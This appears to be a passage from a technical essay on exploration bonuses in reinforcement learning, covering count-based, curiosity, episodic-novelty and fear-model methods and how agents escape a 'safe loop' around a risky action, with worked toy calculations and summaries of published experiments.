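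The idea comes from the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, in which the first update erases the starting value H. Starting the table at zero and adding H to every untried action would therefore have the same effect. A network can't overwrite a value completely in one update, so OPIQ reduces the added value gradually instead of all at once.

The agent uses Q⁺ when it chooses an action. It also uses Q⁺ in the update, where the target becomes

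r + β / √N(s,a) + gamma max Q⁺(s′,·)

OPIQ thus applies counts in three places: in the choice, in the value of the next state (the bootstrapping) and as a reward bonus.

The corridor of three risky moves shows what optimistic bootstrapping adds. The first move gives −5 and leads to a place where the next move is untried. If all values start at 0 and the reward bonus is left out, ordinary Q-learning gives the first move a value of −2.5. With C at 100, the next move has a Q⁺ of 100, and the first move gets

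0 + 0.5 [−5 + 0.9 × 100 − 0] = 42.5

The agent is now drawn back to the corridor because it contains something untried.

But optimistic bootstrapping also inflates the value of the safe loop. With C = 10 and M = 0.5 in the two rooms, again without the reward bonus, the door's Q⁺ is about 2.1 after one bad result. An agent that uses Q⁺ only for choosing goes back 23 times before it retries the door. If it also uses Q⁺ in the updates, the loop's bonuses add up tenfold, and the agent retries the door only after about 2,300 round trips.

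The deep version has separate constants for choosing actions and for bootstrapping. In a maze where the goal gives +10, the best settings were M = 2, with C = 100 for choosing and C = 0.01 for bootstrapping. With these numbers in the two rooms, ignoring the small reward bonus, the agent would go back twice before its first retry and three more times after a second bad result. A third bad result would lock it in, since −8.75 + 100/16 is negative. One agent in 125 gets three bad results at the outset.

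**The theorem and two counterexamples.** For the table version, Rashid and colleagues prove that the regret is of the same order as in the first bound of Jin and colleagues, √(H⁴ S A T) apart from logarithms, if M is at least 1. For a smaller M there is an extra term,

H¹⁺ᴹ S A T¹⁻ᴹ

which grows faster than √T when M is below one half, because the bonus then fades too slowly.

In the first counterexample, the agent ignores the bonus when it chooses an action. A single state has two actions that always give rewards of 0.1 and 1, and all values start at 0. The agent picks at random the first time. If it picks the worse action, that action's value rises above 0 and the agent never tries the other. Half of all agents therefore get 0.9 less than they could in every episode. A reward bonus doesn't help because it only raises the value of the action already tried, and optimistic bootstrapping doesn't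 help either. The two rooms have the same problem without the rule about untried actions. If an agent with a reward bonus went back on its first visit to B, it would never try the door.

The second counterexample removes the reward bonus and keeps the other two parts. One action gives a reward of 1 with probability a and otherwise 0, while the other always gives a fixed reward less than a. With a = 0.5, a fixed reward of 0.25, C = 1 and M = 2, an agent that gets 0 on its first try of the better action assigns that action a Q⁺ of 0 + 1/4. The other action's Q⁺ is always above 0.25, so the agent never returns to the better one. Half of all agents fail this way. This is the same problem as the door, and a bonus that shrinks too fast doesn't solve it.

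Rashid and colleagues give no such counterexample for optimistic bootstrapping. The evidence that it matters comes from experiments.

Rashid and colleagues tested OPIQ in the chain and maze used to test optimistic starting values, and in *Montezuma's Revenge*. They compared it with versions that lacked one part. To count how often the agent had tried each action in a state, they used hashing in the chain and maze and reduced screen images to a coarse grid in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

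- *In the chain*, a deep Q-network with only a reward bonus couldn't find the far end reliably, and OPIQ clearly did better. Without optimistic bootstrapping, OPIQ performed worse and its runs varied much more. Without the reward bonus, it did about as well but less consistently.
- *In the maze*, the reduced versions of OPIQ found the goal too. The version without optimistic bootstrapping was less stable. The one without the reward bonus did much worse than the others, which surprised Rashid and colleagues because nothing in the maze is random. They suspect that the bonus makes the values easier for a network to learn.
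- *In Montezuma's Revenge*, the hardest test, OPIQ had a quarter of the usual training time. It reliably reached 12 rooms and scored significantly more than the other methods. Removing optimistic bootstrapping made little difference to the typical result but increased the variation between runs.

The most useful comparison comes from the maze. The network with only a reward bonus never found the goal, but OPIQ without optimistic bootstrapping did, and the only difference between them is that OPIQ also adds a bonus when the agent chooses an action.

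These results call for some caution because OPIQ has more constants to tune than most of its rivals, and the results use the best settings for each method. *Montezuma's Revenge* also had only four runs per method. More importantly for the safe loop, neither the chain nor the maze contains any negative reward, so the agents had to find something distant but never had to return to something that had hurt them. The two-room figures suggest that OPIQ would help with the safe loop too, provided C is large compared with the penalty.

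### What newer methods count

Recent work has mostly changed what the agent counts or replaced the count with another measure of uncertainty. *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with continuous environments, where the chance of visiting exactly the same state twice can be zero. Its bonus uses random features of the state to estimate how much information the agent would gain. A direct formula gives the bonus, so the method doesn't need a second network to learn it and has fewer sensitive settings to tune.

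Other researchers have applied count-based bonuses to training language models, where the model is the agent and its actions produce text. *Count Counts* (2025) uses count-based rewards to encourage exploration in reasoning. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) bases exploration on the outcomes of the model's attempts, and one of its methods uses a bonus from the same family as the classic count-based ones. *CDE* (2025) describes related work that adds a count-based bonus to training on human preferences. It also cites evidence that undirected randomness brings no significant gains in language-model training.

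*Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) trains a model to explore within a single line of reasoning, whereas standard methods add up visits over many training episodes. It rewards longer reasoning so that the model covers as many different states as possible, a goal it takes from count-based bonuses.

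## Do curiosity bonuses break the loop?

A count-based bonus must decide when two states are the same, which is hard when the agent sees its environment as images. A *curiosity bonus* avoids counting by training the agent to predict what it will observe and giving it extra reward when the prediction is wrong. Predictions are usually poor in unfamiliar places and improve with practice, so a large error suggests the agent has found something new.

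### Rewarding wrong predictions

An agent could predict the next image pixel by pixel, but then leaves moving in a breeze would keep it curious forever, because it can't predict where each leaf will be. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, use this example to argue that an agent should predict only what it can influence or what can affect it. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module, or ICM, does the following each time an action a takes the agent from state s to state s′:

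1. A neural network φ turns the two observations into lists of numbers, the features φ(s) and φ(s′).
2. An *inverse model* guesses from these features which action the agent took. Training it also trains φ, so the features keep whatever helps to identify the action and have no reason to keep the leaves.
3. A *forward model* predicts the new features from φ(s) and a. Its prediction is φ̂(s′).
4. The agent receives the bonus (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖², and the forward model learns from the same error.

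The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences, and the constant η scales the bonus.

Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in a nine-room 3D maze based on the game *Doom*, where the only reward was for reaching a goal. When agents started 270 steps from the goal, the ICM agent learned the task in every run, while an agent without the bonus never learned it. When they started 350 steps away, the ICM agent succeeded in about two thirds of its runs, and a version that predicted pixels never succeeded. ICM still worked in the 270-step task when white noise filled 40% of the image, but the pixel version struggled.

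Their test in *Super Mario Bros.* is closer to the safe loop. Agents that received only the curiosity bonus crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge enemies, but they couldn't get past a pit 38% of the way through. Jumping over the pit takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. An agent that falls in dies and receives no further bonus, so it has no evidence that anything lies beyond the pit.

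### Curiosity in the two rooms

A simple model is enough for the two rooms. For each action, it gives every possible next observation (room A, room B, a good ending, a bad ending) a score that starts at 0. After each try, the target is 1 for the observation that followed and 0 for the others. The bonus is β times the sum of the squared gaps between scores and targets, and every score then moves halfway to its target. The bonus for the first try of any action is therefore β, as with counts. Walking always has the same result, so its bonus falls to β/4 on the second try and β/16 on the third, and is soon close to zero.

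The agent receives this bonus as reward, so the bonus must outweigh the fear, as a count-based one must, and β again has to be above 10.

When β is above 10, the curiosity bonus works much faster than the count-based one. With β at 12 and the same settings as before, the value of going back climbs to about 8.6, then drops below the door's value of 1 after 34 round trips. The count-based bonus took about 14,400 round trips because β/√N shrinks so slowly that the value of going back stays above the door's.

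### The attraction of noise

The door's result is random, so its bonus never disappears. Even a perfect model can only give the good ending a probability of 0.8 and the bad one 0.2. The bonus is the sum of the squared gaps between these predictions and the result, where the ending that happens counts as 1 and the other as 0. This makes the bonus 0.08 after a good result and 1.28 after a bad one, or 0.32 on average, however many times the agent has taken the door.

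This happens to protect the agent from the loop. With β at 12, a bad result gives a reward of −10 but also a bonus of about 15, so once the model is accurate, repeated bad results can't push the door's value below zero.

But the bonus does not depend on whether the door is worth taking. Suppose the odds were reversed, so that the door gave −10 four times in five and was worth −6 on average. The prediction error would still average 0.32. With β at 20, the bonus would add 6.4 and the combined value would be 0.4, so an agent with accurate values would keep taking the door while losing an average of 6 in real reward each time. If the door gave −10 every time, the model would soon predict this, the bonus would fade and the agent would stop. This kind of curiosity therefore draws an agent to random dangers but soon stops drawing it to predictable ones.

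Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent gets stuck in front of a television that changes channels at random. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested this by adding a TV to a nine-room maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. One of the two versions they tested used features from an inverse model, as ICM does. Such features can leave out noise that has nothing to do with the agent, but here the agent's own action changed the channel.

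The door might be an easier case for ICM. ICM's features only need to show that the agent went through the door, which is equally clear from either ending. If the features don't distinguish a good ending from a bad one, the prediction error can fade.

### Random network distillation

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of prediction error: too little experience, randomness in the prediction target, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best model. Only the first indicates that something is new. The paper's method, RND, removes the second and third by giving the agent a different prediction task.

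RND uses two neural networks that both take in an observation x. The *target network* f has random weights that never change. The *predictor network* f̂ learns to reproduce the target's output on the observations the agent encounters. The bonus is

‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target's output is meaningless, but it never changes for a given observation, so the predictor can learn it. The predictor's error then shows how familiar the observation is. The agent no longer has to predict what will happen next.

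In the two rooms, the endings behind the door are two fixed observations. The predictor learns both, so the bonus fades even though the agent still can't tell which one will come. A TV showing fresh static might be harder to learn, because the predictor would never have seen the exact image before.

Burda and colleagues compared RND with a forward-prediction bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*, keeping the rest of the agent the same. The forward-prediction bonus created a new loop, in which the agent went back and forth between two rooms. This happened because the agent's last action sometimes repeats at random in their version of the game, so an agent near the boundary can't predict which room it will be in next. The forward-prediction agent's final average score was 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent without a bonus and 8,152 for RND.

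Another remedy is to reward improvement in the predictions instead of the error. The door would stop producing a bonus once its error leveled off at 0.32. According to Burda and colleagues, such methods tend to need too much computation to scale well. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) keeps RND's two networks but draws the target's output from a normal distribution, aiming to make the bonus more consistent.

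### Does death deter a curious agent?

The door ends the episode, so its appeal depends on whether the agent counts bonuses it could earn in later episodes. If it doesn't, the agent gives up all future bonuses by going through the door, but can keep earning them by pacing. A positive bonus then rewards the agent for staying alive. According to the large-scale study, an agent can score highly in *Breakout* when its only reward is +1 for every step it survives.

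Burda and colleagues therefore removed the end-of-episode signal in that study, so that death was an ordinary transition back to the start of the game. Their agents still avoided dying, because the start was familiar and earned them little bonus. An agent that has paced between rooms A and B for a long time loses no bonus by being sent back to the start, because those rooms are already just as familiar.

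This also lowers the bonus the agent needs in the two rooms. After the first walk, moving from A to B has a value of β/2. If curiosity continues across episodes, the first, unlucky try of the door gives

0 + 0.5 [−10 + β + 0.9 × β/2 − 0] = 0.725β − 5

This is positive for any β above 6.9, instead of 10. With β at 12, the door's value is 3.7 instead of 1.

The RND paper makes the same argument with a human player, Alice, who tries a difficult jump to reach a secret room. If her future return dropped to zero at "game over", she might be too cautious to try, but her actual loss is the time it takes to play back to the same place. Counting the game's own rewards past "game over" would be risky, because an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever. RND agents therefore learn one value for game rewards within an episode and another for bonuses across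 episodes, and act on the sum.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents that received only the curiosity bonus explored more rooms when the bonus continued across episodes, and one run reached 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level. The difference was smaller when the agents also received the game's rewards.

Burda and colleagues found that once an RND agent had collected all the rewards it could get reliably, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, which they call "dancing with skulls". In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. It behaved similarly in *Pitfall!*. They suggest that these moments keep earning a bonus because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. This shows that a curiosity bonus can keep an agent close to danger, but it doesn't show that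 the agent overcame a strongly negative learned value, since *Montezuma's Revenge* doesn't subtract points for a lost life.

### Novelty within one episode

The bonuses described so far measure *lifelong novelty*, which compares an observation with everything the agent has ever seen. *Episodic novelty* compares it only with what the agent has seen in the current episode, so it resets each episode.

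Lifelong novelty alone can cause pacing. *BeBold* (2020) describes how an agent that can undo its moves may go back and forth between a new state and the one before it, collecting the bonus each time. Its solution is to pay the bonus only on the first visit to a state in each episode. NovelD, which Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, describe, uses the same rule. When the agent moves from s to s′, the bonus is

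max[ w(s′) − c × w(s), 0 ] if this is the first visit to s′ in the episode, and 0 otherwise

where w is the RND error and c is a constant. The agent earns something only when it moves from familiar ground to less familiar ground, and only once per episode for each state. Pacing between A and B soon earns nothing.

Counting first visits to exact observations is of little use if every observation is unique. Henaff and colleagues found that NovelD failed completely on two tasks from MiniHack, a set of dungeon puzzles, because the observation included a clock. Counting only the agent's position solved just one of the tasks, and counting only the on-screen messages solved just the other.

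Their own method, E3B, works with features instead. For a state with features φ(s), the bonus is

φ(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s), where C = λI + the sum of φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ over earlier states in the episode

The matrix C records which combinations of features have already occurred in the episode and how strongly. Its inverse makes the bonus large for features that point in a new direction and small for familiar ones. The term λI, a small constant times the identity matrix, makes C invertible at the start. The features come from an inverse model, as in ICM. If each state has its own feature, the bonus for a state is about 1/N, where N is the number of visits to it in this episode.

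If λ is 1 and the bonus is multiplied by β, successive arrivals in room B earn β, β/2, β/3 and so on until the episode ends. If the ending behind the door has its own observation, that observation is new in every episode and always earns the full β, even if the door gives −10 every time. NovelD's bonus for the same ending fades across episodes because it also depends on lifelong novelty.

Henaff and colleagues removed the part that counts visits within an episode from NovelD and two similar methods, RIDE and AGAC. All three then stopped learning on MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds whose layout changes from one episode to the next. Because of these changes, a place that looks familiar may still be worth exploring. E3B achieved the best results at the time on 16 MiniHack tasks.

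### How much do curiosity bonuses help?

In an early comparison, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), Taïga, Fedus and colleagues added several bonuses to the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, an improved deep Q-network. The newer bonuses brought no significant improvement on *Montezuma's Revenge* or on a set of seven Atari games known for difficult exploration. On easier games, the bonuses sometimes did worse than epsilon-greedy choice. Some of the progress credited to bonuses may therefore have come from other differences between the agents. Later methods did better against other curiosity bonuses. For example, *BYOL-Explore* (2022), which uses one prediction error both to train its model and to reward the agent, outperformed RND and ICM on the ten Atari games hardest to explore.

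Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, also kept the learning algorithm fixed, using PPO, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. They trained agents for 40 million frames on four MiniGrid tasks, with five runs for each combination of method and task. They tested a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state, as well as ICM, a bonus for acting randomly, and DIAYN, which rewards learning distinguishable skills.

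They recorded when each agent found the goal for the first, second and third time, because an agent can find a goal by luck without learning to return to it. The table gives the average number of frames before the third success.

| Task | No bonus | State counts | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 28,000 | 32,000 | 18,000 |
| Red and blue doors | 27,000 | 34,000 | 162,000 |
| Four rooms | 150,000 | 52,000 | 275,000 |
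| Key and door, large grid | 3,187,000 | 783,000 | 1,684,000 |
| Key and door, small grid, seen as images | 76,000 | 144,000 | 714,000 |

Bonuses helped most in the large grid where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and then reach the goal. ICM took more than twice as long as counting there, but only about half as long as no bonus. On two of the easier tasks, ICM was slower than no bonus. When the agents saw images instead of compact codes for each square, counting had to rely on hashing, and both bonuses were slower than no bonus on the key-and-door task.

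Results varied widely between runs. For state counts on the large grid, the standard deviation was 616,000 frames. These tasks, like the chain and maze used to test OPIQ, have no negative rewards, so they don't test whether an agent returns to an action that once went badly.

### When the bonus changes the best behaviour

The reversed door shows that a bonus can make a harmful action optimal for the combined reward. More training doesn't help, because an agent that learns the combined values perfectly will still go through that door.

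Potential-based shaping avoids this, but its potential Φ depends only on the state, while a curiosity bonus also depends on what the agent has already seen. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) tested E3B and NovelD on tasks with penalties. They point out that neither bonus is potential-based, so either may change the optimal behaviour.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extend the potential to the agent's whole history h, which includes everything it has observed during training. The bonus for a step that extends h to h′ becomes

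gamma × Φ(h′) − Φ(h)

Φ can now depend on how much the agent has learned as well as where it is. The discounted sum of an episode's bonuses adds and subtracts each intermediate potential once, so only the first and last remain.

They prove that such a bonus eventually stops mattering if Φ never falls and has an upper limit. Φ must then level off, after which no behaviour can gain more than a tiny amount of bonus over another, so whatever is best for the combined reward is also nearly best for the real reward. The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length. If an episode ends early, as it does at the door, the agent must receive the remaining bonuses at the final step.

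Lidayan and colleagues tested the idea on Mountain Car, where a car in a valley has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. Each step gives a reward of −1, and episodes last at most 200 steps. When the car received a bonus for its current distance from the lowest point, the agents learned to avoid the goal so that they could keep collecting the bonus. When Φ was instead the greatest distance reached so far, slightly smoothed, the agents learned to reach the goal sooner than agents without a bonus.

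The same approach can make curiosity resistant to noise if Φ is the best accuracy that the agent's forward model has reached so far on a fixed set of transitions. Neither a noisy TV nor the door can raise this accuracy forever, and the door's remaining error of 0.32 would produce no bonus. To keep new states attractive, Lidayan and colleagues add an ordinary potential for each state, equal to the prediction error of a model that stays fixed during an episode.

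Their guarantee concerns which behaviour is best, but an agent may still fail to find that behaviour. If the door's value is −5, a greedy agent won't go through it, so it never receives the bonus for what it would learn there.

### Losing the way back

A bonus that fades can also disappear too early. Suppose an agent explores half of a long corridor, then leaves and thoroughly explores a second one. The explored half of the first corridor is now familiar and earns no bonus, so the bonus no longer leads the agent through it to the unexplored half. Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues call this *detachment*. If the first steps of the first corridor also carry penalties, the agent learns negative values for them, and no bonus remains to offset those values.

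Pathak and colleagues saw a related problem in *Super Mario Bros.* An agent trained on the first level covered an average distance of 319 on the third level without further training, but only 98 after training there with curiosity as its only reward. It already knew the part of the level before a difficult obstacle, so it received almost no bonus, and its behaviour deteriorated.

Ecoffet and colleagues developed Go-Explore in response. It keeps an archive of the places the agent has reached and how it got there. The agent repeatedly returns to a place picked from the archive, without exploring on the way, and then explores from there. In the original version, it explores by taking random actions. The agent returns by restoring a saved state of the simulator, by replaying its earlier actions, or by following a policy trained to reach chosen places. In a later phase, an agent can learn a more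 reliable policy from the best routes found.

The archive frees the agent from the safe loop because neither returning nor exploring depends on the door's learned value. When the method starts from room B and picks one of the two actions at random, it takes the door half the time, even if the door's value is −5. In the corridor of three risky moves, it can save the place it reached after the first move and continue from there, so it doesn't need three lucky choices in a row. But it also ignores low values that are accurate, so it would take a door that always gave −10 just as often.

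## What happens to neural-network agents when danger is penalised?

Most benchmarks for exploration bonuses contain no negative rewards. Malegaonkar and colleagues added a small penalty for mistakes to a task that agents could already solve some of the time, and every agent without an exploration bonus then stopped attempting the task.

### A small cost on a hidden path

The task is a grid with an invisible path from a fixed starting cell to a visible goal. An agent that steps off the path falls and returns to the start. The path stays the same throughout an episode, which lasts at most 128 steps, and changes between episodes. The agent has to find the path by trial and error and remember it after each fall. Reaching the goal gives +1. In the penalty version, each step off the path also gives −1/128, or about −0.008.

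Malegaonkar and colleagues trained the agents with PPO, using six kinds of network, five with memory and one without. They ran each combination of network, bonus and reward for 20 million steps with ten random seeds. The table gives the percentage of test episodes in which the agent reached the goal, averaged over the last fifth of the tests.

| Network | No penalty, no bonus | Penalty, no bonus | Penalty, E3B | Penalty, NovelD |
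|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14 | 0 | 17 | 13 |
| LSTM | 14 | 0 | 17 | 13 |
| RetNet | 16 | 0 | 55 | 57 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17 | 0 | 58 | 59 |
| Mamba-2 | 20 | 0 | 31 | 25 |
| No memory | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both bonuses, which reward novelty within an episode, restored most of the performance lost to the penalty. With E3B, for example, RetNet reached 55% with the penalty and 56% without it. GRU and LSTM recovered too, but only to about the 14% they had reached with neither a penalty nor a bonus. The GRU agent with E3B searched, falling 14 times per episode, but it rarely used what it found to reach the goal.

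According to Malegaonkar and colleagues, the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged because falls are avoidable. That holds for an agent that knows the path, but one that doesn't will have to fall a few times while searching for it. Searching is still clearly worthwhile. The GatedDeltaNet agent with E3B fell about seven times per episode, for a total penalty of 0.055, and reached the goal, which gives a reward of 1, more than half the time.

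### Signs of the loop

Over the last 80% of training, the agents without a bonus had a median of zero falls per episode, and their episodes lasted exactly 128 steps. The critic, the part of a PPO agent that predicts future reward, had almost no error, which corresponds to the zero temporal-difference errors in the two rooms. The critic predicts no reward and the agent receives none, so there is little for training to correct.

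The agents' choices stayed highly random rather than following one fixed cycle, but the agents kept to cells where nothing bad happened. A designer who watches for agents that have settled on a single action would miss this loop, and the disappearing penalties and shrinking error look like progress. The warning sign is episodes that always reach the time limit with no penalties and no successes.

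Malegaonkar and colleagues describe this as a failure of sampling. The agents without a bonus never reached the goal in 20 million steps, so they had no good result to learn from. In the runs the paper lists, agents with a bonus first reached the goal after 337 to 9,376 steps.

Those early first successes are puzzling because 11 of the 12 came before the agent's first update, which the listed settings place after 8,192 steps. A bonus can't affect behaviour before that update, so agents without one should have been just as likely to succeed that early. These timings don't affect the final success rates, but they weaken the claim that agents without a bonus never saw the reward.

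### Why a small bonus was enough

In the two rooms, a bonus added to the reward had to outweigh the fear. On the hidden path, E3B's bonus averaged 2.6 times the penalty per step and NovelD's only 0.3 times, yet both methods worked about equally well. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that the bonus does not have to outweigh the penalty to end the stagnation.

The learning method probably explains part of the difference. A greedy agent with alpha at 0.5 stops choosing the door after one bad result, whereas PPO lowers the probability of a bad action in small steps and keeps sampling it for a while. The bonus only has to keep the agent searching until it reaches the goal a few times. After that, the goal's reward keeps the agent returning, since one success offsets the penalty from 128 falls.

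The NovelD bonus may well have exceeded the penalty on steps where the agent entered a new cell, even though the averages don't show this. NovelD gives a bonus only on first visits, so the bonus is concentrated on a few steps. An average of 0.0023 per step adds up to 0.29 over a full episode, as much as the total penalty for 38 falls, and the GatedDeltaNet agent with NovelD fell fewer than seven times per episode.

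Exploration bonuses can also reduce success. When Malegaonkar and colleagues roughly tripled the E3B bonus in the version without a penalty, two networks' success rates after 5 million steps fell from about 22% to zero, although they ran this test only once per network. E3B also did harm when the reward already guided the agent. When the agent received +0.1 for each step of progress along the path, RetNet succeeded 75% of the time without a bonus and 61% with E3B.

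### A loop without a penalty, and a penalty without a loop

Another version of the task had no penalty but gave a reward of about 0.0008 each time the agent re-entered a cell it had already visited. An agent that did this forever would collect a discounted total of at most 0.16, far less than the 1 for reaching the goal, yet the success rates of the five networks with memory fell to between 2% and 7%. E3B raised RetNet's success rate to 55% and GatedDeltaNet's to 62%. A safe loop can therefore form without a feared state, when revisiting cells brings a small reward and the agent hasn't yet found anything better.

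In a second task, the agent sees an object near the start, walks down a corridor and has to pick the matching object at a junction. Here a penalty of 1/845 per move caused no collapse. GRU, LSTM and RetNet stayed at about 50%, which is what guessing would give. GatedDeltaNet fell from 76% to 68%, and Mamba-2 from 86% to 79%.

Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute this to the agent having nowhere to stay without a penalty, which would fit the two-room analysis. But their appendix mentions a "done" action that carries no penalty and that the agent could repeat for the whole episode, so the task doesn't isolate the effect of a penalty-free refuge. A simpler explanation is that the reward is easy to find. An agent that wanders for 100 moves and then guesses loses 0.12 and earns 0.5 on average, so it has a reason to keep moving before it has learned the task.

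### How a network spreads fear

A network computes all its values from shared weights, so updating the value of one action also shifts the values of actions that the network represents similarly.

Suppose room B has a second door that always gives +10, and that in the network, 60% of any change to the first door's value carries over to the second. An unlucky try lowers the first door's value by 5. In a table, the second door's value stays at 0, the same as going back, so the agent may try it. In the network, the second door's value falls to 0.6 × (−5) = −3. If the value of going back is still 0, a greedy agent using the network avoids both doors, though it has never had a bad result with the second.

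Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, observed something similar in the grid world Island Navigation. The agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water, which gives a negative reward and ends the episode. They trained a deep Q-network on four layouts with different starts, goals and water cells. The agent explored at first, then moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode timed out after 100 steps. It had no action for standing still, so it avoided the water by pacing, as in the two rooms.

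The first agent's action values had become low everywhere, even in cells far from the water. Mani and colleagues gave another agent each cell's distance to the nearest water as an extra input. It learned low values near the water and high ones elsewhere, explored more widely and found the best policy. The first agent struggled at least partly because it couldn't tell risky cells from safe ones.

A second experiment used constrained learning, in which the agent maximises reward while keeping an unwanted outcome below a set limit. A simulated robot hand had to turn a pen to a target position, and the limit applied to the expected number of drops per episode. As Mani and colleagues lowered the limit, the hand dropped the pen less often but got worse at the task. At a limit of one drop in 100 episodes, it stopped moving.

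They attribute both results to *primacy bias*, the lasting influence of early experience on a network. Early failures make the agent cautious, so it gathers little new data and the network keeps learning from a narrow set of experiences. One known remedy is to reset the network periodically, but on the island this led to many more failures without a significant improvement in performance, because the agent had to relearn about the water each time.

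### Telling the agent how close danger is

Mani and colleagues propose letting the agent learn the missing distance information. A second network estimates, for each state, how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state in exactly one step, two steps and so on, up to a fixed horizon. It learns from the agent's recent episodes, in which each state is labelled with the number of steps until a failure, if one occurred. The main network receives these estimates as an additional input.

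They added this to several constrained-learning methods, with five runs each. For CPO, the method used in the pen experiment, the average return with the pen rose from 4,154 to 7,176, while failures during training fell from 6,667 to 4,797. In a driving simulator, CPO's success rate rose from 9% to 47%, though with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. TRPO-PID's success rate rose only from 8% to 12%.

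These results don't show that the remedy gets a frozen agent moving again. For the main comparison on the pen task, Mani and colleagues set the cost limit to 0.1 because agents learned nothing at a limit of 0. On the island, they supplied the true distances instead of having the agent learn them. The method also misses distant dangers, since it rates the start of a long one-way track as safe even if the track ends in disaster.

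It wouldn't help much in the two rooms either, because it describes how dangerous a state is, and both actions in room B start from the same state. It can limit how far fear spreads into safe places, but the door's own value would still be wrong.

### Forgetting the danger

Shared weights can also erase a justified fear. Suppose the first door now always gives −10, and the agent discovers that the second door is good. As its value for the second door rises by 13, from −3 to 10, 60% of that rise carries over to the first door, whose value climbs from −5 to 2.8. The agent now expects a positive reward from the first door, although it hasn't tried that door again. Replaying the old accident would correct this, but a replay memory of limited size eventually discards that experience.

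*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) showed a deep Q-network repeating a mistake it had learned to avoid in a deliberately simple game. A player on a slope steps left or right, with some random noise in the movement. Each step earns more reward the higher the player stands, but going over the top ends the episode. The network quickly learned to stay near the top without falling. With further training, it switched to always moving right and fell again. A successful agent stops producing examples of falls, so these become a tiny part of its training data.

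Their remedy was a separate *fear model*, a network that estimates the probability F(s) that state s will soon lead to a catastrophe. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the agent stores the last few states before it in a danger memory that it keeps permanently. The number of states stored is the *fear radius*. Other states go into a safe memory, and the model trains on equal numbers from both. The Q-learning target then becomes

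r + max Q(s′,·) − λ F(s′)

where λ sets the strength of the fear. (Their formula leaves out the discount factor.)

The agents on the slope stopped falling within 14 runs when the radius was 5 and λ was 40. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, a radius of 5 worked only in some runs because five steps before a fall is usually too late to save the pole. A radius of 20 gave enough warning. Replaying catastrophes more often, without a fear model, did not improve on the ordinary network.

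The results on Atari games were more mixed. The fear model raised scores in all three games tested, but in *Seaquest* the agent died about as often as it did without the model. In *Freeway*, the agent with the fear model learned to cross the road, while the ordinary agent never scored in the time allowed. Adding fear can therefore help exploration if it steers the agent away from dangers it doesn't need to face.

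Lipton and colleagues also proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters dangerous states with probability at most ε, the fear penalty lowers the agent's average reward by at most λε. This guarantee is useful only if the best policy rarely goes near danger. In the two rooms, the best policy passes through B, one step from a possible −10, in every episode. A fear model would treat the approach to the door as dangerous and make the loop harder to leave.

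More recent evidence suggests that a network's action values can stop signalling danger without any drop in performance. In *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues (2025) trained deep Q-networks to pass through a narrow gap between two cliffs. They measured the spread of action values in each state, which is large where a wrong move matters. In agents whose rate of random moves declined on a fixed schedule, the spread around the gap grew and then shrank, while their rewards stayed high.

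A second group of agents reduced random moves only when their average reward improved, and mostly kept the distinction. Both groups entered the gap about 6,000 times. The second group more often moved left or right within it and so gained more experience there, while the first more often moved up or down into the cliffs. In a motorway simulator, the first group again lost the distinction as random moves became rare, and the second kept it in three of four test situations. Each group had only five agents, but the results suggest that continued exploration helps agents keep a justified fear as well as correct a mistaken one.

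### Penalising the cycle itself

A designer can also penalise the agent for looping in its refuge. In *Cyclophobic Reinforcement Learning*, Wagner, Arndt and colleagues (2023) have the agent keep a list of the state-action pairs it has taken in the current episode. If its next pair is already on the list, the step that led there receives a reward of −1. The agent learns with Sarsa, which passes the penalty back to earlier steps.

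In the two rooms, with alpha at 0.5, gamma at 0.9 and the door at −5 after an unlucky first try, the agent's first walk from A to B in the next episode is free. After that every step leads to a repeat and costs 1:

| Round trip | Value of A to B | Value of going back to A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −0.73 | −1.08 |
| 5 | −2.44 | −2.69 |
| 10 | −4.59 | −4.77 |
| 11 | −4.94 | −5.11 |

The agent retries the door after 11 round trips, compared with 10 for an ordinary step cost of 1. The advantage is that the agent isn't penalised for walking straight to the door, because the list starts empty in each episode. But the limits are the same as for the step cost. The loop's value can't fall below −10, and the penalty for pacing would also drive the agent through a door that always gave −5.

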